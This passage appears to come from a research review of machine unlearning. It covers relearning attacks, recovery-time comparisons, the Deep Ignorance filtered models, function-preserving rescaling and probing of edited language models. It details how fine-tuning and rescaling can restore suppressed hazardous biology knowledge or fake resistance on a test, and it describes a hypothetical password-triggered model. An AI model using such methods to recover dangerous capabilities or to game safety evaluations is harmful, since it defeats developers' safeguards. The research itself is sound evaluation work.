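That control is practical for image classifiers. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues used them in *From Dormant to Deleted* (NeurIPS 2025) because they could retrain such small networks from scratch without the forget set, and because it is clear which images the network should forget. They trained a network with about 11 million weights on 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, then tried to make it unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Several methods appeared to succeed, lowering accuracy on the 500 pictures to about 50%, roughly the same as for a network retrained without them.

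They then fine-tuned the edited networks on the retain set alone, which contained none of the 500 pictures. For several methods, accuracy on those pictures rose to nearly 100%. The retrained network, fine-tuned in the same way, stayed at about 50%. The retain set therefore did not teach the network to recognise the pictures, so the difference must come from information that the edits had failed to remove.

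The result depends on the pictures being unusual. The retrained network could already recognise typical or randomly chosen aeroplanes almost perfectly from the remaining aeroplanes, so there was nothing to recover. Fine-tuning on new pictures instead of the retain set had a somewhat weaker effect. The gap was smaller on a set of larger photographs. There, a network treated with SCRUB, a method that pushes a model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones, went from 86% to 93%, while the retrained network went from 68% to 64%.

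Edits that moved the weights further from their original values were more resistant to recovery. After Siddiqui and colleagues added random noise to every weight and then trained on the retain set, the later attack raised accuracy on the forgotten pictures only from 46% to 59%. But the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures. These results may not fully apply to language models, which are far larger and hold knowledge that is much harder to trace to particular examples.

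### Why harmless text can undo an edit

If the new data don't contain the forgotten facts, something else in them must undo the edit. In the knowledge graphs, *When Forgotten Facts Return* traces the recovery to a side effect of unlearning. To make the model forget a fact about a person, the unlearning method moves that person's row of numbers, which also damages true facts about the same person. Further training on those true facts moves the row back, which also restores the forgotten fact.

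*Rethinking Benign Relearning* repeated BLUR's tests and found that text on the same subject has much less advantage over other text in reviving a memory than BLUR's results suggested. BLUR trained for one pass through each set of texts, so larger sets got more training steps. When all sets got the same number of steps and the best result counted, most of the advantage disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

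The paper's explanation is that the form of the fine-tuning sentences matters more than their subject. In its TOFU experiment, a Llama model unlearned the names of ten authors, which it had learned as answers to questions of the form "What is the full name of the author born in…?" Fine-tuning on other facts about these authors never brought back any of the names, but fine-tuning on the same form of question about different authors brought back 80% of them after 23 steps. A model retrained without the ten authors recovered none of the names after either kind of fine-tuning.

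The reason seems to be that unlearning mostly suppressed the opening of the answer. The answers all began with something like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning made the model much worse at producing these words than at producing the names. When the researchers supplied the opening, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time, without further training. Paraphrasing the forget-set questions before unlearning largely fixed this. The success rate with the supplied opening fell to 30% after 25 unlearning steps and to zero after that. After 50 or more unlearning steps, further training no longer recovered the names.

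An earlier experiment by Hu and colleagues fits this explanation, although they interpreted it as an effect of relatedness. They trained a model on lists of English first names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony", and then made it unlearn the pair. Fine-tuning on English text that stopped at "Anthony" brought "Mark" back in every case. Japanese text that ended with the same name did so in only 9% of cases, no better than gibberish, so the shared word was not enough. Besides the form of the text, the effect depended on how strongly the model had linked the two names. "Mark" always came back when the pair had appeared seven times in the training data, came back in 23% of cases when it had appeared three times, and never came back when it had appeared once.

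A biology experiment in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* is less conclusive. Fine-tuning on nonsense sentences with the same structure as a forgotten passage almost fully restored the model's answers about that passage. But the nonsense sentences still named the enzyme the passage was about, so they shared some of its subject as well as its structure.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives theoretical conditions under which training on related text raises the probability of the forgotten answers, even if the text contains none of them. Its assumptions hold for knowledge that a model learned by fine-tuning, as in TOFU, but not for knowledge from pretraining, which is usually what developers want to remove.

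### A test of the suppression hypothesis

If unlearning mostly adds something that blocks the answers, it should be possible to change how recovery spreads by building the blocks differently. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*. They suspected that an ordinary edit creates one shared "inhibitor" for the whole forget set, so fine-tuning on any part of the set removes the inhibitor for all of it.

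They divided the forget set into A, B and C, and unlearned it in three stages. They first unlearned A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearned A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearned all three. If each stage adds its own inhibitor, three inhibitors block A and only one blocks C. Fine-tuning on C should then lift the last stage's inhibitor but leave A blocked, while fine-tuning on A should lift all three and bring back C as well.

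In a toy problem with points on a plane and two parts, A and B, relearning B restored accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning but only to 30% after layered unlearning. The table shows the results for Zephyr-7B on WMDP, unlearned with RMU. The attacker fine-tuned either on multiple-choice questions or on the raw text the questions were based on.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | RMU, questions | RMU, raw text | Layered RMU, questions | Layered RMU, raw text |
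|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43% | 50% | 26% | 36% |
| A | C | 45% | 49% | 50% | 54% |

The barrier worked in only one direction, as the hypothesis predicts. This is good evidence that unlearning adds removable blocks, because if each edit deleted the facts, the order of deletion should not affect which of them fine-tuning can bring back. However, Qian and colleagues inferred the inhibitors from the model's behaviour and did not locate them in the language model.

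Ordinary fine-tuning can also suppress knowledge unintentionally. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, studied models that seemed to forget old facts while learning new ones. Sometimes the old facts came back temporarily as training on the new ones continued. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts, so the updates had made those facts inaccessible without erasing them.

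### Why failed recovery proves less

A successful attack shows that an edit is reversible at that attack's budget. Deeb and Roger recovered 88% of the accuracy with 628 questions and a modest search over learning rates, so the edits they attacked can't reasonably be called irreversible against an attacker with the same resources. If the test facts were also independent of the training facts, the attack shows that the edits had not removed the knowledge. Both conclusions hold even if many other attacks fail.

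A failed attack shows only that this attack did not work. After an attacker fine-tuned a Layered RMU model on multiple-choice questions about C, the model scored 26% on A, which looks like complete ignorance. The same edited model scored 36% when the attacker instead fine-tuned it on the raw text about C. Some of the extra ten points may be new learning, since raw text also helped against ordinary RMU, but the 26% was not enough to show that A was gone.

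The choice of fine-tuning settings can matter just as much. When Deeb and Roger attacked RepNoise, a safeguard designed to resist fine-tuning, they had to search more widely over learning rates and training lengths before the protected model did as well as the original. The form of the final test matters too. Hu and colleagues easily restored multiple-choice answers after RMU but could not get the model to complete sentences with the same knowledge, so they could have reported either success or failure depending on which test they chose.

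Even a thorough version of this attack could miss knowledge that is still in the weights. Deeb and Roger note that an edit might hide each fact in a separate part of the network, so that recovering some facts does not help recover the rest. A comment under Roger's post describes a worse case, in which a model recalls the dangerous material only when the prompt contains a password. If such a model also resisted fine-tuning, the attack would recover nothing, even though anyone with the password could still retrieve the material.

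The birthdays are a real example of this uncertainty. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were below 35%. The model that never learned the birthdays would score roughly the same if the original knew nearly all of them. The two methods may have removed the birthdays, or they may have suppressed each one separately. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is relatively superficial and easier to reverse. If so, tests on invented facts can make unlearning look better than it is on knowledge from pretraining.

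In an earlier version of the same experiment, the attack did recover the information, but the list mistakenly included a few names more than once, with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for the two methods. If a few repeated names can make that much difference, one failed attack on one set of facts is weak evidence for removal.

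The same caution applies to more recent methods. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that, in tests on three language models, knowledge unlearned with JensUn++ did not resurface after fine-tuning on the retain set. This is a better result than many earlier methods achieved, and it is relevant to customers who fine-tune a model for harmless purposes. But it doesn't show what an attacker could recover by fine-tuning on part of the forget set.

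Slow recovery is similarly ambiguous, because a model that relearns slowly may still contain what it seems to have lost. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that no longer used some of its rules. The longer this fine-tuning lasted, the longer the networks took to relearn the missing rules. Relearning rules at the lowest level of the grammar took more steps than learning them from random weights, because training first had to undo the suppression.

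## Recovery compared with learning for the first time

A recovery time means little on its own, because knowledge that survived an edit can be slow to recover and knowledge that was erased can be quick to relearn. It helps to run the same attack on a comparison model built in the same way as the edited model but never trained on the data in question. If the edited model regains the knowledge no faster than the comparison model acquires it, the edit has left nothing that saves an attacker any work.

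*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) shows why this comparison is needed. Researchers fine-tuned image classifiers to unlearn a class of pictures, and repeated this for ten classes. One relearning attack then raised average accuracy on the unlearned class from 3% to 59%. The same attack raised the accuracy of networks retrained without the class from 0% to 70%. Those networks had no knowledge of the class to recover, so the attack must have supplied the ability itself, and recovery to 59% is no evidence that the fine-tuned networks had retained any.

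### A ratio of recovery times

Let $\theta_u$ be the edited weights, $\theta_n$ the weights of the never-trained comparison model, and $\tau$ the recovery time under the fastest attack in a stated family. The comparison is then a single number:

$$R = \frac{\tau(\theta_u)}{\tau(\theta_n)}$$

If $R$ is close to 1, the edited model relearns no faster than a model learning for the first time. If it is far below 1, something in the edited weights speeds up relearning. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an older measure with the same interpretation, the Anamnesis Index, which counts passes through the forgotten data until a model comes within a chosen margin of the original accuracy.

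Suppose an attacker wants a model to score 60% on a biology test and tries two learning rates. At the lower rate, the edited model needs 1,800 updates and the never-trained model needs 2,000, so the ratio is 0.9 and the edit looks almost perfect. At the higher rate, the edited model needs 100 updates and the never-trained model needs 500, so the ratio is 0.2. The fastest attack on each model uses the higher rate, so $R$ is 0.2. A developer who tried only the lower rate would not see that the edited model can reach 60% in a fifth as many updates as the never-trained model.

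A model can be poorly protected even if the ratio is near 1. Suppose the edited model had needed 490 updates at the higher rate instead of 100. The ratio would be 0.98, but anyone who could run 490 updates would still get the capability.

When the ratio is well above 1, the extra time might come from damage to the model's general ability to learn, or from a suppression that training has to undo first, as happened with the artificial grammar. It can't come from more thorough removal, because no model can know less about a subject than one that never studied it.

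Researchers can also fix the number of updates and compare how much each model recovers. *UNO* (2025) does this for image generators by attacking each model with 50 updates and counting how many more of its pictures then show the forgotten class. It divides that increase by the increase in a model retrained without the class. On handwritten digits, every edited model produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained model did, but on celebrity faces, every edited model recovered more. A good result on one kind of data is therefore weak evidence about another.

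The choice of comparison model can decide the outcome. Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news articles into four topics. They then made it confuse two of the topics, world news and business, until its accuracy on them was 53%, where guessing gives 50%. At the fastest of three learning rates, the edited model took 252 updates on average to recover, while a copy of BERT-Tiny that had never learned to sort news took 75. The ratio of about 3.4 makes it look as if the edit made the model harder to teach than one that had never learned the task.

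A network with random weights had not reached the target after 1,000 updates, so the edited model was at least four times as fast. Neither comparison is ideal, because the random network had not been trained on any English, and the copy that had never learned to sort news scored only 34% on the two topics the edited model was supposed to keep, against 96% for the edited model. A fair comparison model should match the edited one on everything except the forgotten subject.

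### Adding up the delay

A recovery time records only when a model crosses a threshold. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose a measure that uses the whole path. Let $\Phi(\theta_t)$ be the model's error on the forget set after $t$ updates of relearning, and $\Phi^*$ the error when relearning is complete. The relearning convergence delay is the total excess error along the way:

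$$\text{RCD} = \sum_{t=0}^{K}\big[\Phi(\theta_t) - \Phi^*\big]$$

Their formal definition sums excess error over infinitely many updates, but in practice they stop after $K$. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one model's excess error runs 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and another's runs 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0. Both have the same recovery time, three updates, but their delays are the sums 0.9 and 1.4. The second model's delay is larger because its error stayed high for longer.

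Tran and Woo also prove a limit on the delay under plain gradient descent:

$$0 \le \text{RCD} \le \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\,\big[L(\theta_u) - L^*\big]$$

Here $L(\theta_u)-L^*$ is how far the loss on the forget set starts above its minimum, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss at the edited weights. When the two curvatures differ greatly, the loss resembles a long, narrow valley. Gradient descent must take small steps to avoid overshooting the steep sides, so it moves slowly along the floor. If the largest curvature is 100 times the smallest and the loss starts 2 above its minimum, the delay is at most 200.

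The proof gives an upper limit on how long relearning takes. It assumes that the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so gradient descent can't get stuck on the way down. Neural networks don't have convex losses. Their loss has no curvature in some directions of the weights, which makes the limit infinite, and curves downwards in others, which makes it meaningless. Even with a convex loss, a defender would need a lower limit that guarantees relearning takes long enough.

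Tran and Woo nevertheless used the formula to design an unlearning method. The method raises the loss on the forget set and repeatedly mixes random noise into the weights, which is meant to increase the ratio of curvatures. On image classifiers, it produced a long delay and kept accuracy close to that of retrained networks. A damaged network can also show a long delay. A competing method, SalUn, produced one, but in one test its accuracy on the training pictures it was meant to keep was only 57%, against 93% for a retrained network.

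The advantage disappeared when the optimiser changed. For Stable Diffusion, an image generator, Tran and Woo used Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. When they added both parts of their method to two existing methods, the delay fell from 538 to 517 for one and from 530 to 507 for the other. The models became slightly easier to retrain on the forgotten material, the opposite of what would be expected from the theory.

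### Deep Ignorance, a large never-trained model

Most researchers can't afford to train a comparison model of realistic size that was never trained on the material in question. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several, each with 6.9 billion weights, by filtering that material out of the training data. They also trained an unfiltered model of the same design. They trained every model on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models received as much text as the unfiltered one.

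Their stronger filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, removing 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A weaker version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a classifier, which restored about half of them. The list caught 98% of the target papers in tests, but roughly half of what it flagged was something else, and it included terms as general as "bioinformatics". The filtered models may therefore lack much ordinary biology and take longer to learn the target than a model that lacked only the target. Even an edit that removed all of the target and nothing else could appear to leave a head start when compared with them.

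The table shows how the models scored before any attack. The second column leaves out 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. For the third column, the models rated each possible answer separately and never saw the options together.

| Model | All WMDP-Bio questions | Without known shortcuts | Answers rated separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
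| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

With the stronger filter, the score in the third column is no better than guessing, while general ability is nearly intact. Shortcuts therefore probably account for much of the filtered models' higher scores on the full test.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning each one for two passes through 24,453 research papers, including those behind the WMDP-Bio questions. That came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. They ran this attack four times, twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA, and each run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. They report that the filtered models substantially resisted the attack for the full 10,000 steps.

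For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, which trains LoRA corrections to turn the activations on hazardous text away from their original directions. Some of these models also received latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs a model's activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour and trains the model against it. They estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as these safeguards.

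The approaches differed even more clearly after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology tests did not change. This is what we should expect if circuit breaking suppresses knowledge and filtering keeps a model from learning it, because unrelated text can undo suppression but can't teach a model virology.

The result applies to knowledge and may not apply to tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest that a model can be abusive without any precise knowledge, so leaving out the worst examples doesn't make the behaviour hard to learn. A model that has never seen such behaviour is therefore a less useful standard, because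 it may still learn the behaviour easily.

### A faster attack on the filtered model

A few months later, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, attacked the model with the stronger filter. At a learning rate of 0.00003, the model passed 60% on WMDP-Bio after an average of 126 steps, but at a third of that rate it reached only 47.6% after 510 steps. Each step used six questions, so the faster attack needed only about 750 questions, whereas training on 305 million tokens of research papers had not succeeded.

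The most likely explanation is the training material. O'Brien and colleagues trained on background papers, while the February attack used 1,020 questions from WMDP-Bio itself and kept 255 for the test. The attacked model scored higher than the 52.8% that the unfiltered model got before any attack. The training questions are unlikely to have taught it more hazardous biology than the unfiltered model had learned from its whole training set. More probably, the attack mostly taught it how to do well on this test.

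A model can answer many WMDP-Bio questions correctly without the knowledge they are meant to test. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three other models the answer options without the questions, they still scored between 50% and 55%, so the 60% threshold is not far above what a model can reach without seeing the questions. Some questions also overlap, so a question in the training set may reveal the answer to one in the test set. Deeb and Roger pruned WMDP heavily because of this overlap.

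General practice with multiple-choice questions, the simplest version of this explanation, is not enough to explain the attack's effect. When O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 other multiple-choice questions, both models' scores on the harder WMDP-Bio questions rose by only about two points. The attack must therefore have taught the model shortcuts or facts specific to WMDP-Bio, or made it better at using biology that the filter had missed. Repeating the attack with the shortcut questions removed would help to decide between these possibilities.

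The February experiments also lack the most important comparison, because Rosati and colleagues did not report the same attack on the unfiltered model. They did attack Llama-3.1-8B, which took 10 steps at the same learning rate, and nine edited Llama models, which took between 20 and 66. The filtered model was slower than all of these. But Llama differs from it in much more than its knowledge of biology, so the ratio of their times would not be meaningful.

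An attacker who wants dangerous knowledge gains little from a model that has become good at picking the longest answer, so the attack does not refute O'Brien and colleagues' result. But it does show that "resistant for 10,000 steps" applies to one kind of training text and particular tests, and that the same model can look weak on a different combination of text and tests.

### Rescaling the filtered model

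In October, Rosati and colleagues raised a more fundamental objection, arguing that the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models could come from the scale of certain weights rather than from what the models had learned. They used function-preserving rescaling, which is easiest to understand with two weights.

Suppose that two models each output the product of two numbers, $a$ and $b$. In the first model, both numbers are 1. In the second, $a$ is 8 and $b$ is 1/8. Both models output 1, so no test of the output can distinguish them. Suppose we then train both to output 2, with a loss of half the squared distance from 2 and a learning rate of 0.01. Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to the other. After one step, both numbers in the first model are 1.01, so its output rises to 1.02. In the second model, $a$ barely changes, but $b$ grows from 0.125 to 0.205, so its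 output rises to 1.64.

Language models contain many such products. For example, a model multiplies numbers called queries by numbers called keys to calculate how much one token should draw on another. Rosati and colleagues multiplied all the weights that produce queries in the filtered model by 8 and divided all those that produce keys by 8. This required no data or training and did not change the model's outputs. They also divided the unfiltered model's query weights by 24 and multiplied its key weights by 24.

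They then trained all four versions for one pass through 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions, using 293 updates of plain gradient descent. The table gives averages from three runs that differed only in the order of the questions. The last column shows the median number of updates needed to reach 60% on the training questions.

| Model | Training questions | 100 held-out questions | Updates to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
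| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled by 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled by 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

The ratio of recovery times can make knowledge appear to be gone when it is still there, as these numbers show. If the filtered model is the never-trained comparison and the unfiltered model is the "edited" one, with nothing removed, the ratio is 125/150, or about 0.83, which correctly reflects the unfiltered model's small head start. After the slowing rescaling, the ratio is 225/150, or 1.5, so the model appears to have no biology knowledge left even though it still has all of it. A developer could pass a simple version of the test by rescaling, without removing any knowledge.

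The scrubbed BERT-Tiny model shows the same effect. One copy needed 280 updates to recover before rescaling and only 25 after, which took it from far slower than the never-trained copy to three times as fast. To correct for this, the comparison should include rescaling among the attacks and use the fastest version of both the edited and the never-trained model. Neither experiment does this fully, since Rosati and colleagues did not rescale the never-trained BERT-Tiny.

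For the large models, they conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance once they account for rescaling. Their evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because they used rescaling to speed up the filtered model but never tried to speed up the unfiltered one. If the same rescaling also helped the unfiltered model, the gap between the two would reopen.

A higher learning rate might also give part of the benefit without rescaling. In the example with two numbers, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.32 takes the first model from 1 to 1.74 in one step, further than rescaling took the second. Rosati and colleagues used one learning rate for all four versions of the large model, so the original filtered model may have trained in steps that were too small. They also used plain gradient descent, while most people fine-tune language models with Adam, which responds differently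 to rescaling.

The near-tie of 69.3% and 68.9% is for questions the models were training on. On the held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered model 60%. With only 100 questions, chance typically moves a score by about five points, and all three runs used the same 100, so averaging the runs doesn't remove this source of error. The six-point gap could be real or due to chance. This attack also trained the models on test questions, so it raises the same doubts about shortcuts as the February attack.

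Rescaling raised the filtered model's held-out score by almost nine points without adding any information, so some of the resistance in the original comparison could come from the scale of that model's weights. To find out how much, researchers would need to repeat the 10,000-step fine-tuning attack on research papers, using the best rescaling and learning rate for each model.

### Cheaper routes to the same standard

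Each training run by O'Brien and colleagues took about 15,600 H100 hours, and their computing contract for all the pretraining cost $476,000. A second run for comparison would cost far more for a frontier model. Two proposals aim to produce something close to a model never trained on the material in another way.

The first is distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the predictions of a "teacher" model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), the teacher has already gone through an ordinary unlearning method such as RMU, and the student starts from random weights. The student has access to the teacher's predictions but not its weights, so it cannot learn knowledge that was suppressed but not removed, as long as that knowledge no longer affects the predictions.

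The remaining risk is that the suppression is incomplete. A teacher that still assigns slightly more probability to right answers than to wrong ones can pass that difference on to the student, even if it never outputs a right answer.

The experiments paired English text with Korean text in one case and with arithmetic in the other. They compared how the suppressed teacher, the distilled student and a model trained on filtered data relearned what they were missing. O'Brien and colleagues cite the results as support for their view that a model can be made robustly ignorant, but note that the models had at most 500 million weights and that the attacks lasted at most 500 steps. The method saved no training steps in this comparison, because each student received as many updates as the original model had in pretraining. A developer does avoid having to find and remove every relevant document, since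 the student learns from the teacher's predictions instead of the original text.

The second proposal confines the unwanted knowledge to weights that the developer can delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) does this during the original training run:

1. The developer reserves some of the weights for the forget set.
2. When the model trains on a forget-set document, only the reserved weights change.
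3. When it trains on a retain-set document, the reserved weights count as zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
4. At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

An earlier method, gradient routing, blocked the training signal at the network's activations instead of at its weights. This disturbed the updates to other weights and let more information from the forget set reach the part of the network that the developer wanted to keep. With the newer method, the remaining weights have never received an update from a document labelled as part of the forget set.

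The labels are therefore the method's main weakness, as they are for filtering. An unlabeled hazardous document will train the ordinary weights, and deleting the reserved ones will not remove what the model learned from it. The developer also has to choose the subject before training starts, so the method can't repair an existing model. However, one training run yields both a full model and a reduced one, and the developer could keep the first in-house and release the second. Rosati and colleagues did not include the method in their February attacks because they tested only models that other researchers had made public.

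## Probing a changed model for what remains

A probe is a small model or measurement that a tester applies to a network's activations to see what information they carry. It leaves the edited weights unchanged and takes much less compute than a relearning attack, which has to train the edited model and may require a second model trained from scratch for a fair comparison. If a developer claims to have removed a fact and a probe can still find it in the activations, the claim is false, even if the model never gives the fact in an answer.

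### How a probe works

*LUMOS* (2026), which traces facts from training data to a model's answers, describes a typical procedure:

1. Write out each question twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one, preferably a wrong answer that the model itself has produced.
2. Run the model on both versions and record the activations at the last token in every layer.
3. For each layer, train a classifier to tell correct answers from wrong ones.
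4. Choose the layer that does best on a second set of questions, and report its result on a third.

The classifier is usually a logistic regression. If $h$ is the list of activations, it calculates the probability that the answer is correct as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where training sets the numbers $w$ and $b$. This is a linear probe, because it uses the activations only through the weighted sum $w\cdot h$. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token, so the probe has 4,097 weights, against 8 billion in the model.

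*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) uses linear probes because they are simple and therefore less likely than more powerful classifiers to learn the answers themselves, but it points out that this is no guarantee. Testers therefore need a control, such as the same probe trained on shuffled labels or on a model that never learned the facts. If the control does equally well, the probe has not detected any knowledge.

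The logit lens needs no training. In its last step, a language model multiplies the final layer's activations by an output matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) explains that this often works because the activations there already resemble predictions of the next token. Suppose somebody asks an edited model when the World Health Organization was founded. If "1948" has the highest score in a middle layer but the model answers "1952", the later layers are probably suppressing the right answer. Because the lens is not trained, it cannot have learned the date from the tester's examples. But it can miss an answer that the middle layers represent differently from the final layer. A variant called the tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer to reduce this problem.

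### Information that the model does not use

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not be using it. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, probed Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million weights that can recite several software licences almost word for word. They trained linear probes to distinguish memorised texts from paraphrases of them, and tested each probe on a text left out of its training. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe to distinguish two sets of paraphrases that the model had not memorised. In the best layer, the memorisation probe was 64 percentage points more accurate than the control.

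They then removed the direction $w$ that the probe relied on from that layer's activations:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot w)\,w$$

Here $w$ has length 1. The probe's advantage in that layer fell to 16 points, but the model still recited the texts, and the typical probability it gave each token fell by at most about 11%. The model therefore did not depend much on the information the probe had found.

To show that a model still uses something it learned, researchers have to test how that knowledge affects its output. In the artificial-grammar experiments of *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, the networks soon stopped generating text with the rules missing from the fine-tuning data. But when a prompt used those rules, the networks still interpreted them correctly and made nearly the best possible predictions. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training,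 around the time the networks' activations began to represent the missing rules differently from the rules they had kept.

The time needed to suppress the behaviour grew as $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, while the time before the internal representation changed grew as $1/\eta^2$. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the first delay and quadruples the second. A developer who stops fine-tuning as soon as the unwanted behaviour disappears may leave the knowledge behind it nearly intact.

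### Usable information

If a probe fails, the model may still contain the information in a form that the probe cannot detect. Suppose two activations are each 0 or 1, and the answer is "yes" only when they differ. Together they determine the answer, but no linear probe can get more than three of the four combinations right.

Usable information is information that a limited decoder can extract. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a family of decoders, such as all linear probes, and $Y$ the answer. The usable information is the amount by which seeing the activations lowers the best achievable loss:

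$$U_{\mathcal{D}} = \min_{g}\,\mathbb{E}[-\log g(Y)] \;-\; \min_{g\in\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}[-\log g(Y\mid h)]$$

The first term is the loss of the best guess without the activations. For a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, this loss is 0.69, using natural logarithms. If a linear probe has a loss of 0.20 on new examples, the activations contain at least 0.49 of usable information for linear probes.

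Adding decoders to the family can raise $U_{\mathcal{D}}$ but never lower it. A success with a linear probe therefore holds for every wider family, but a failure doesn't rule out success with a decoder outside the family, or with a better probe inside it that the tester didn't find.

Rupa and Andy give two examples of probes misleadingly failing to detect memorised text. They fine-tuned Pythia-70M on a new text until it could recite it almost perfectly, but a probe trained on texts memorised during pretraining scored 50% on it, the same as guessing. They also trained a version of the model to defeat linear probes. In one layer, a new linear probe scored 54.8%, but the best non-linear classifier scored 78.9%. Some of that gap may be luck, since they had only seven memorised texts and tried several classifiers.

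The model's own output layer is a limited decoder too. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that this layer can discard information that the activations contain. The model's output probabilities depend only on the differences between token scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves them unchanged. If a secret affects the activations only along a direction that raises all the scores equally, it has no effect on the output.

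Their theorem also covers directions that raise the scores almost equally. Let $S$ be the secret, $C$ the text so far, $R$ the final activations and $Z$ the next token. Let $\mu_S$ be the average position along the direction for each secret, $\tau^2$ the variance of the random noise around it, and $\varepsilon$ a limit on how unequally a move of one unit changes the scores. If the noise is normally distributed and independent of the secret and the text, then

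$$I(S;Z\mid C)\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S;R)\ge \tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right),$$

where $N$ measures how spread out the values of $\mu_S$ are. Making $\varepsilon$ zero hides the secret from the output completely, but the amount in the activations doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. The theorem proves that an edit could hide information in this way, not that existing edits do.

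Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output layer for each layer of several edited models, using part of the forget set, and tested these output layers on the rest. Earlier work with linear probes had found little left in the activations of models edited with RMU, but the new output layers recovered a good deal of the forgotten material.

One question came from MUSE, a benchmark in which models have to forget news articles or books. The question was what year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party, and the correct answer is 2005. Three edited versions of LLaMA2-7B answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the decoders at layer 28 recovered 2005 from all three.

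This example also shows why a comparison model that was never trained on the article is important. The couple's civil partnership in December 2005 was widely reported, so a decoder might recover the right year even from that model. The decoders also have far more weights than a linear probe (about 131 million for a LLaMA2-7B output layer), which gives them more capacity to produce answers on their own.

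Training a model against such decoders gives some protection from relearning. Reisizadeh and colleagues did this with an unlearning method called PARS, which they compared with SAM, a method designed to resist relearning. After a relearning attack on the news articles, the PARS model scored 61% lower than the SAM model at reproducing the text, but only 19% lower at answering questions about the articles.

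### A secret that was gone from the output

To test existing edits more cleanly, Rupa and Andy trained a network with about 810,000 weights to complete nine openings with fixed secrets. They edited it with MEMIT, which changes the weights in which a model stores an association. In a separate experiment, they trained the original network to imitate a "clean" one, which had been trained on the same openings but always with different random continuations. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish the nine openings from nine control openings, and tested it only on openings left out of its training.

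| Network | Minimum probability of the secret | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.98 | 100% |
| After MEMIT | 0.00008 | 100% |
| After imitating the clean network | 0.00003 | 92.2% |
| Clean network | 0.000007 | 66.1% |

The probe's score on the clean network is the baseline, since that network contains no secrets. The probe scores far higher on both edited networks, although their outputs show almost as little knowledge of the secrets as the clean network's. This is consistent with *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, because the students there started from random weights, while this network started from weights that already contained the secrets.

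But the probe only sorts openings into two groups. It could succeed because the edited network still distinguishes openings that once had a fixed continuation, even if it has lost the continuations themselves. That would refute a claim that the edit removed every trace of the training data, but not a claim that it removed the secrets.

In a related experiment with one secret, the probe again scored 100% after an edit had suppressed the behaviour, and a single training step on the secret restored the behaviour. Both results are weak evidence that the secret had survived the edit. With only one secret, the probe just had to recognise one text, so Rupa and Andy call it "saturated by construction". The fast recovery is hard to interpret because the step trained the network on the secret itself, and they report no such test on a network that had never seen the secret. Even the unedited network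 took two steps by the same measure.

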